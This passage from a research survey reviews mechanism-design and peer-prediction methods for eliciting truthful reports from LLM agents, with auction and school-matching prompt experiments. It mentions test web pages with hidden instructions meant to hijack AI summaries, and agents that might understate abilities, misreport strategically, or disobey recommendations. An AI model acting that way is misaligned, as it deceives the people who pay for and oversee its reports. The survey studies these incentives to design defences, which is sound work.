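With 20 answers and judges who match 80% of the time, as before, each part would typically have 4 answers that both call correct, 4 that both call incorrect and one disagreement in each direction. Then *ad* − *bc* is 15 in each part, and the payment is 225. A judge that calls everything correct gets 0. A judge that reverses all its answers gets −15 in each part, but the product is again 225.

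So this formula pays a judge the same even if it alone reverses its answers, whereas correlated agreement would cost that judge 0.6 per question. The formula's guarantee is stronger, however, because truthful judging maximises a judge's expected payment whatever strategies the others use, though reversing its answers pays just as much. The proof assumes that the tasks are similar, that each judge uses one strategy for all of them, and that the judges' opinions are independent once the true answer is fixed.

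Chen and colleagues defend this last assumption by noting that the judges run separately. That stops the judges from copying each other, but they can still make the same errors. Two of the three, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, come from the Qwen family and may well share some misconceptions.

For ten rounds on eight tasks, the judges learned from their payments by raising the probability of verdicts that would have paid more, without any change to the underlying models' weights. The proof that they converge to truthful judging applies only if they stay close to a truthful policy from the start, and it relies on assumptions about how payments behave near that policy. It therefore doesn't show that a judge that had already followed bad advice would recover.

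In the experiments, the majority vote of the judges was 87.0% accurate on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, it was 70.7% accurate compared with 60.0%. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, it was 22.5% accurate compared with 18.1%, but both results are below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

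The results for individual judges are harder to interpret. On ARC-Challenge, the best judge improved from 82.9% to 85.0%, while the other two rose from 57.2% and 59.8% to about 86%. If the weakest judge's private information were only its initial verdicts, truthful reporting would have left its accuracy at 57%. Chen and colleagues believe that the payments draw out knowledge the models already had. But the weaker judges may have learned to match the strongest one, which would be closer to conformity than to honest reporting. We can't tell from accuracy alone which explanation is right. The main experiments also included no judges that coordinated on false verdicts.

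### Paying sources with visibility

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) uses inclusion in an AI-written summary as a reward for honesty, since search engines can't easily pay websites for it. To score a page, the paper's system, Truthful Text Summarization, drafts a summary from other pages and splits it into claims. A language model then records whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim. The system applies a version of correlated agreement to these stances, drops pages that score below a threshold, and writes a new summary from the rest. Because the claims come from other pages, an author can't choose which claims the system uses to score her page.

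The expected score has a simple form. Let π be the share of claims that are true, and let a page's informativeness η be the probability that it supports a true claim minus the probability that it supports a false one. If two pages address every claim, the expected score from comparing them is

2π(1 − π) × η₁ × η₂.

Suppose half of the claims are true and each page is correct about 89% of the time. Each η is then about 0.77, and the score is 0.3, the same as for the two honest agents above. If 90% of the claims are true, the score falls to about 0.11, so good pages become harder to distinguish from bad ones. The score is also proportional to the share of claims that a page addresses.

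Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough claims, an author does at least as well by researching and reporting truthfully as by any other strategy, and strictly better than by ignoring the facts. The result requires that the pages' errors be independent given the truth and that the other pages be informative on average. With a cutoff, the number of claims matters because a dishonest page can pass by luck. In the example with η at 0.77, if a dishonest author misstates half of her stances, the formal bound requires about 600 claims to guarantee that she gains no more than a tenth of the value of inclusion. A handful of web pages rarely contains that many, although far fewer would probably be enough.

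The main experiments used about 2,400 questions from two datasets, Natural Questions and ClashEval. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote four detailed accurate pages, one short accurate page and two pages that gave the same wrong answer, one of which also contained instructions meant to hijack the summary. On Natural Questions, the summaries gave the right answer 72.3% of the time, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary summary of all the pages and 38.6% for one that kept only claims with majority support. On ClashEval, the figures were 77.1%, 15.6% and 38.4%.

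The method also penalized some honest pages for saying little. On Natural Questions, the short accurate page addressed few claims, so it scored 0.039 on average, below the inclusion threshold of 0.06.

#### A test against coordinated sources

In a separate test on ClashEval, Jiang and colleagues added four pages designed to contradict every claim. They compared their rule with one that scored each page by its agreement with the majority.

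| | Majority rule | Correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Score of accurate pages | −0.28 to −0.21 | 0.030 to 0.032 |
| Score of pages that contradict everything | 0.93 to 0.94 | 0.0003 to 0.0006 |
| Score of the page with hijacking instructions | 0.63 | 0.002 |
| Summaries with the right answer | 9.5% | 74.2% |

This is strong evidence against the advice to give the same answer to everything. But the researchers had lowered the inclusion threshold from 0.06 to 0.01 for this test. At 0.06, the average accurate page would also have fallen below the threshold, so an operator would need to notice the coordinated pages or use a threshold that adapts to them.

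A coordinated group could also support one false story and contradict whatever conflicts with it. Two of the seven pages in the main experiments did this, and both scored low. If most of the pages supported the same false story, the assumption that peers are informative on average would fail, and honest pages could score worst. Jiang and colleagues did not report a test of this case.

They also tested the system on 43 questions with real web pages, adding hidden instructions to one inaccurate page per question and generating another deceptive page where necessary. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 65.9%, and the page with hidden instructions scored clearly lowest. But the other deceptive page averaged 0.047, almost the same as the lowest-scoring group of accurate pages, which averaged 0.049. The method seems better at catching crude manipulation than plausible mistakes on real websites.

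### When the designer does not know how much to pay

An agent may also skip the work and answer at random. Suppose watching a lesson costs each agent $1 and the office pays $4 per point under correlated agreement. If the agents' judgments match 80% of the time, honest work earns $1.20 on average, which covers the cost. If they match only 60% of the time, it earns $0.40, and an agent does better by guessing, which earns nothing on average but avoids the $1 cost. The office therefore has to know how often the agents' judgments match to set the pay. It can learn this only from their reports, which may be guesses if it starts out paying too little.

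*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this circularity for a designer who starts without knowing how signals are distributed. The mechanism estimates the distribution from past reports and keeps a set of distributions that fit the data. It then finds the lowest payments that make honest work the agents' best choice under every distribution in the set. As reports accumulate, the set shrinks, and the designer can safely pay less.

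Han and colleagues prove that this keeps agents truthful with high probability. The total extra cost, relative to what a designer who knew the distribution from the start would pay, grows roughly with the number of agents times the square root of the number of rounds. With 100 times as many rounds, the total extra cost is about 10 times as large, so the extra cost per round falls to about a tenth. In the worst case, no adaptive mechanism that preserves truthfulness can do substantially better.

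Han and colleagues show that reports support the best possible decisions exactly when every agent does the work and reports its observation under some one-to-one relabelling. An agent that always swaps yes and no therefore loses no information, provided that the person using the reports knows about the swap, whereas an agent that always says yes reveals nothing about what it observed.

The guarantee assumes that agents care only about the current round's payment. An agent that also cares about later payments might report badly in early rounds to make the designer believe that honest work needs high pay. Users who overstate their values to their own bidding agents exploit repeated play in a similar way.

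### When the mechanism also recommends an action

In all these schemes, the agent's job ends with its report. Many AI agents also act after reporting, and a mechanism may privately recommend an action to each one. Under the *revelation principle*, a standard result about mechanisms that collect reports, a simpler mechanism can achieve any outcome that another mechanism achieves in equilibrium. The simpler mechanism collects agents' private information and makes truthful reporting optimal. If agents act afterwards, it also sends each one a private recommendation and makes following it optimal.

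*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends this principle to agents that interact with a designer over time. An agent reports its private information, may learn more, and then chooses an action that the designer may be unable to see. Tian stresses that honesty and obedience must hold together, because an agent can both misreport and disobey.

Suppose a client hires an agent to clean a database, and only the agent can see whether its condition is good or bad. If the agent reports "bad", the client pays 10 and recommends a full check. If it reports "good", the client pays 4 and recommends a quick check. A full check costs the agent 8 and a quick one costs 1. A quick check of a bad database leaves errors that later cost the agent 12.

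An agent with a good database earns 3 if it reports honestly and follows the recommendation. It earns 2 if it lies but follows the recommendation, and loses 4 if it is honest but does a full check instead. Neither change alone raises its earnings, but it earns 9 if it reports "bad" and then does only a quick check. The client can remove this incentive by paying 10 for either report, but it then pays more for easy jobs.

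Outside advice can affect both the agent's report and its action. An agent may change its report if it is falsely told that clients drop agents with bad databases. It may also change its action if it is falsely told that errors never come to light. If an agent with a bad database believes this second claim, it loses 5 under the corrected payments.

Even accurate advice can do damage, because some recommendations work only if agents don't know what others have been told. In the game of Chicken that Duffy and Feltovich used, suppose a mediator chooses with equal probability among three recommendations: both players cooperate, only the first defects, or only the second defects. A player told to cooperate expects 5 from cooperating and 4.5 from defecting, so it should cooperate. If an outsider truthfully reveals that the other player was also told to cooperate, the player does better by defecting,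 which brings 9 instead of 7.

Tian also models agents that can hide abilities they have but can't always fake ones they lack, building on a static model by Bergemann, Koh and Morris. An agent's report can affect which permissions and jobs it gets later, so the designer can use these as rewards. An adviser who persuaded an agent that strong results would lead to tighter restrictions could give it a reason to understate its ability. The framework is theoretical, so it identifies conditions for honesty and obedience but doesn't measure how often real agents meet them.

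### Payments that a model only reads about

A language model doesn't need money, and it may have no reason to care if its prompt promises a point for each informative agreement. If it doesn't care, a proof that honesty maximises points is little help in predicting what it will report. Evidence from earlier experiments is mixed. GPT-5-mini bid almost optimally in auctions with independent values when told to maximise profit, but telling the advisers studied by Hasani Balyani and colleagues to maximise their own payoff barely changed how much they revealed.

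A promised payment can work as an instruction if the model understands it and tries to follow it. But a model that tries hard to maximise its points might also discover the morning-lesson code.

The objection applies differently to each of these schemes. The agents in Feng and colleagues' theorem choose based on accumulated payoffs, so they are motivated by design, but they are simple algorithms, not language models. Chen and colleagues' judges do update their verdicts based on the payments. Jiang and colleagues' pages were fixed texts that never responded to their scores. The system's summaries improved because it removed bad pages, which works whether or not an author cares about visibility. To test the incentive, Jiang and colleagues flipped more and more of an honest page's stances, and its score fell steadily. This shows that honesty would earn a higher score, but not that authors or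 their agents would become more honest.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, go furthest by training a language model on a peer-prediction reward. A small model, called the expert, predicts one participant's answer before and after seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the log-probability that the expert gives to the first participant's actual answer. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4, for example, the score is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The researchers made 120,000 pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question, and trained the language model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

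Earlier malicious training had made the 8-billion-parameter model less truthful. Training on the peer-prediction reward restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when the expert had 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of a language-model judge, whether the judge had 135 million or 7 billion parameters. In separate tests, such judges did worse than random guessing at telling honest models from deceptive ones when the models were 5 to 20 times larger than the judge. Peer prediction became more reliable as the gap in size grew.

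Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the agents and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest answers form an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher reward. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately optimal when the pool of agents and experts is large and representative. Both results consider only one agent changing its strategy at a time, so they don't rule out a group of agents profiting by agreeing on a falsehood. The training experiment tested whether the model went back to giving correct answers, but not whether it would keep giving them after other agents advised it not to.

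## Presenting the rules so that an agent can see that truth is safe

A strategy-proof mechanism needs no extra payments for honesty, because a truthful report already gets each agent the best outcome available to it. But an agent that doesn't realise this may still misreport, and telling it may not be enough. The organisers of the US residency match, which assigns medical graduates to their first jobs, prominently advise applicants to rank jobs in their true order. In a survey cited in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024), 17% of graduating students said they had not done so.

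Some distrust is justified. The organisers used to give the same assurance that truthful reporting was safe when it wasn't, and Google once wrongly told advertisers that bidding their true value was always best in its auctions. An agent that can check such a claim itself doesn't have to trust whoever makes it.

### Obvious strategy-proofness

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) proposes a stricter standard that accounts for how easy this check is. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if, at every point where truthful play and another course of action first diverge, the worst result of staying truthful is at least as good as the best result of deviating.

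The sealed-bid second-price auction fails this test. Suppose an agent values an item at 30 and is considering a bid of 35. The worst it can do by bidding 30 is lose and earn nothing, while the best it can do by bidding 35 is win at a price near zero and earn almost 30. To see that 30 is still the better bid, the agent has to compare the two for each bid its rivals might make.

Suppose an agent in a rising-price clock auction values the item at 30. The price has reached 20, and another agent advises it to leave now to keep a margin. Leaving earns nothing. Staying until the price reaches 30 earns either nothing or a gain, so it can't turn out worse. Above 30, staying can only bring nothing or a loss, so the agent should leave at that point. It can work this out and reject the bad advice without thinking about its rivals.

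Li proves that a strategy meets this standard exactly when a certain kind of limited reasoner can recognise it as best. This reasoner knows which results each strategy might lead to, but can't make inferences such as "if a bid of 35 would win at a price of 10, so would a bid of 30".

The standard also limits how much an agent has to trust the organiser. Suppose an adviser claims that the auctioneer secretly invents a rival bid just below the highest one. In a sealed-bid auction, a bidder can't check this claim, and if it were true, it would make sense to bid below their value because winners would in effect pay their own bids. In a clock auction, invented rivals could push up the price, but a bidder would still do best by staying in until the price reaches their value.

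Serial dictatorship shows the same contrast. If students submit rankings, a truthful ranking may get a student her third choice, while one with her second choice on top may get her the second. If students instead take turns picking from what is left, no student can do better than picking her favourite. In Li's experiment, 144 participants played in groups of four, and the instructions gave no advice. With submitted rankings, 36% of games ended differently than they would have under truthful play, compared with 7% when players took turns. In the last five rounds of the auctions, the second-highest bid differed from the second-highest value by an average of $4.99 with sealed bids and $1.77 with a clock.

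The clock's advantage may not come from obviousness alone, because Li's clock also showed how many bidders remained. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment with people in which watching a clock and seeing others leave each improved bids, but bidding live had no significant further effect.

#### Where no such format exists

Top trading cycles can't meet the standard with three or more agents. In Li's proof, agents *a*, *b* and *c* each own an item and like both of the others' items better than their own. Suppose *a* makes the first real choice and likes *b*'s item best. If *a* truthfully asks for *b*'s item, *b* and *c* may want each other's items, and *a* is left with its own. If *a* falsely asks for *c*'s item, *c* may want *a*'s, and *a* gets its second choice. The best result of lying is therefore better for *a* than the worst result of telling the truth, and the same argument applies whoever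 goes first.

Deferred acceptance can meet the standard only under some school priorities. One sufficient condition is that if a school ranks one student above a second and the second above a third, no other school ranks the third above the first. H's market does not meet this condition, because B ranks student 1 above student 2 and student 2 above H, while D ranks H above student 1.

Even an obviously strategy-proof game can be hard to play. Li's example is a chess position in which White can force a win. The winning line always wins and no other line can do better, so the winning line meets the definition, but finding it may require planning many moves ahead. A bidder in a clock auction only has to look one step ahead, deciding at each price whether to stay in for the next. Li distinguishes three things a mechanism can require of players: comparing cases, planning their own later moves,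 and reasoning about other players' beliefs.

### Language models on the clock

Zhu and colleagues tested whether formats and explanations built on these ideas help language models. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, choosing models that could follow the tasks but still made mistakes. Each auction had three bidders, with independent values in whole dollars from 0 to 49. The clock price rose in 50-cent steps, and bidders could not see when rivals left.

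Another prompt kept the sealed bid but stated that the bidder either wins and pays the second-highest bid, or loses and pays nothing. It added that the bid determines whether the bidder wins, but not the price.

| Model | Sealed bid: average bid minus value | Sealed bid with outcomes laid out | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | No improvement | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$0.5 | −$1.2 |
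| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.9 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$2.3 | −$0.3 |
| All four | −$2.7 | −$1.1 | −$0.5 |

All four models came closer to their true values with the clock, as most had in Shah and colleagues' earlier auctions. Overbids and underbids can cancel out in these averages, but the clock results were also good when errors couldn't cancel. Losing bidders left within $0.33 to $1.16 of their values on average, depending on the model. The clock hid rivals' exits, so the models can't have improved by learning from them. But the clock also replaces one open-ended number with a series of yes-or-no decisions, and the comparison doesn't show which change mattered.

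Gemini did better with the extra text than with the clock. Claude's average bid did not improve with the text, but its average absolute error fell from $2.02 to $1.11, because its bids became less scattered.

### Sentences that help and prompts that hurt

Each school market had four students and four schools with one seat each, and used deferred acceptance. Zhu and colleagues aimed for 50 markets in each condition. When given only the rules, the models put an average of 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order, which is equivalent to swapping two neighbouring schools in one ranking out of four. The rates ranged from 1.0% for GPT-4o to 7.6% for Gemini.

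The most effective addition was a short explanation of why a rejection is harmless. It began "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate" and explained that a student's ranking sets the order in which schools consider her, not whether they do. The version for auctions explained that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, but not what she pays.

| Addition to the prompt | Average bid minus value | School pairs in the wrong order |
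|---|---|---|
| None | −$2.67 | 4.2% |
| Possible outcomes laid out | −$1.13 | 1.7% |
| Why truth is safe | −$1.53 | 0.2% |
| Think about what others will do | −$3.04 | 5.1% |
| Think about what others expect of you | −$3.47 | 9.1% |
| Plan for one rejection | Not tested | 7.8% |
| Plan for two rejections | Not tested | 5.1% |
| Be averse to risk | −$4.71 | About 19% |

At a rate of 0.2%, the models made roughly one such swap in every 80 rankings. The auction results are less certain. Both helpful texts significantly reduced the absolute error of bids in planned comparisons (p = 0.015 and 0.017), but neither effect was significant at the 5% level after a correction for all 20 prompts in the study.

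Asking models to plan through the rounds of deferred acceptance mostly hurt the performance of GPT-4o and Gemma. When Gemma had to consider where it would apply after one rejection, its error rose from 2.6% to 12.7%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that such prompts start a model reasoning strategically without helping it reach the right conclusion, which gives it more reasons to second-guess its true ranking.

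Prompting agents to think about their opponents also made play worse overall, although Gemini's rankings improved slightly. In auctions, one such prompt helped. It stated that all bidders were rational and knew the others were too, then asked whether they would all settle on one strategy. This reduced the average absolute error from $3.16 to $2.13. It may have worked because it led agents towards a conclusion, while the harmful prompts asked for a forecast.

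Truthful reporting is the best strategy here whatever the agent's attitude to risk, but models told to dislike risk misreported far more. A family that asks its agent to be careful could therefore push it towards the same "safe" ranking that a misleading adviser would recommend.

### One question at a time

Zhu and colleagues also ran deferred acceptance in an obviously strategy-proof format, using priorities that allow it. Students answer questions instead of submitting rankings. A student who has top priority at some remaining school is asked whether a particular school is her favourite of those left. If she says yes, she gets it immediately. If she says no, the procedure continues, and she is sure to end up with a school she likes at least as much as that one, as long as she answers truthfully.

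All four models had a recorded ranking error of zero in this format, but a student who leaves after one answer provides no pair of schools to compare. If she likes school Y best but says yes to W, the scoring program still records zero error.

In a separate count of individual answers and choices, Claude made errors in 16 of 194 decisions (8.2%) and Gemma in 3 of 210 (1.4%), while Gemini made none in 179 and GPT-4o none in 188. These rates can't be compared directly with the share of misordered pairs, so it isn't clear whether the format made the models more truthful.

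In thirteen of its errors, Claude turned down its favourite school. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it told students that a school they declined "remains available", but another student could take that school before the next question. A truthful student loses nothing if this happens, but a student who falsely said no might.

### What the popularity cue can show

Every student in these markets also read that most applicants seemed to favour the schools in a particular order. The order stayed the same in every market even though the schools' values changed, so it gave no real information about demand. Such information is irrelevant under deferred acceptance anyway.

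This is the closest the study comes to misleading advice. When the prompt included the statement about rejections, the models ranked almost perfectly even though the cue was still there, so the cue can have had very little influence left.

But Zhu and colleagues never removed the cue, so the experiment can't show how much of the original 4.2% error it caused, if any. The cue could also affect models differently, since one might move a popular school up because others like it, while another might move it down to avoid the competition. Comparing the false rankings with the popular order would help, but measuring the cue's effect would require a group without it. The cue also came with the rules and contained no recommendation, so it is a poor substitute for another agent urging a student to put D first.

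### Better bids without better explanations

Each model wrote a short plan before bidding. Zhu and colleagues searched 21,990 of these plans for phrases that indicated how the models were reasoning.

Telling models that a bid doesn't set the price reduced the average absolute error from $3.20 to $1.95, but none of the 600 plans written after that statement repeated the point. The share of plans that correctly stated the payment rule was 3.9% without the statement and 2.8% with it. In contrast, asking models to consider the worst case raised the share of plans with worst-case language from 2% to 43% but did not detectably improve bids.

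When a plan named an amount, the model still nearly always bid close to it. The most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, as if the auction were first-price. GPT-4o said it would bid below value in 66% of its first-price plans and 68% of its second-price plans, so a rival's advice to leave a margin would usually match what it already planned to do.

A model may have understood more than it wrote, and a search for phrases can miss the same idea when it is worded differently. The results therefore don't show whether the helpful sentences improved understanding or simply led the models to bid higher.

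People have shown almost the reverse pattern. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) found that many people could learn to calculate the outcomes of deferred acceptance without understanding that ranking truthfully was safe. A description based on the obtainable set conveyed this better than other explanations, but changed behaviour only slightly on average. Participants whose understanding passed a threshold ranked truthfully at very high rates. The study measured understanding with specially designed tests, and such tests would probably reveal more about language models than the models' plans do.

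### More capable models

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues report auctions with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' sealed bids differed from their values by only three cents on average, so there was almost nothing for the helpful texts to improve. Many of the models' plans included a formal argument that truthful bidding was best.

One accurate description nevertheless caused large errors. In it, the highest rival bid was the bidder's "price to win", and anyone who bid more would win and pay that price. This is the obtainable-set explanation of the second-price auction, but without the words "second-highest". Claude Sonnet 5, which had bid exactly its value under the usual description, now missed it by $8.70 on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

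Claude Sonnet 5's errors came from plans that correctly worked out the best bid for a first-price auction, such as 20 for an item worth 30, when the model was in a different kind of auction. A capable model that makes this mistake can place the same bad bid as a model that was misled. An adviser might exploit this by describing the rules confusingly, without recommending any bid.

### Would an explanation stop misleading advice?

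There is good reason to think it might. "Put D first, because you may lose it otherwise" is persuasive only if a rejection by B can make H lose her place at D, and the statement about rejections rules this out. Similarly, the auction statement contradicts advice to leave a margin, which assumes that a bidder's own bid sets the price she pays.

Zhu and colleagues did not test this, and no published experiment appears to have given language-model agents both such an explanation and misleading advice. They ran two pilot conditions in which more capable models read a false statement about safety, but are withholding the results until the co-authors have reviewed them. Those conditions would come close to testing this, although a false statement in the rules may carry more authority than one from another agent.

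The harmful prompts give some reason for doubt, because merely asking models to think about others' behaviour made their reports worse, and much misleading advice also encourages such thinking. For example, a remark that B has six applicants for every seat could lead an agent to forecast the competition even if it has read that rejections are harmless.

An agent that understands an explanation of why a rejection is harmless can use it to refute misleading advice. If it only takes the explanation on trust, like the people in Hermstrüwer's experiment who never saw the rules, it may trust the adviser as well.

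An experiment could separate these cases by giving agents the explanation, the misleading advice, both or neither. If the explanation protects agents, the advice should reduce truthful reporting less among those that have read the explanation. The experimenter should also give the same assurance about rejections under the Boston mechanism, where it would be misleading. An agent that understands the rules should disregard the assurance and put D first when that is the better choice.
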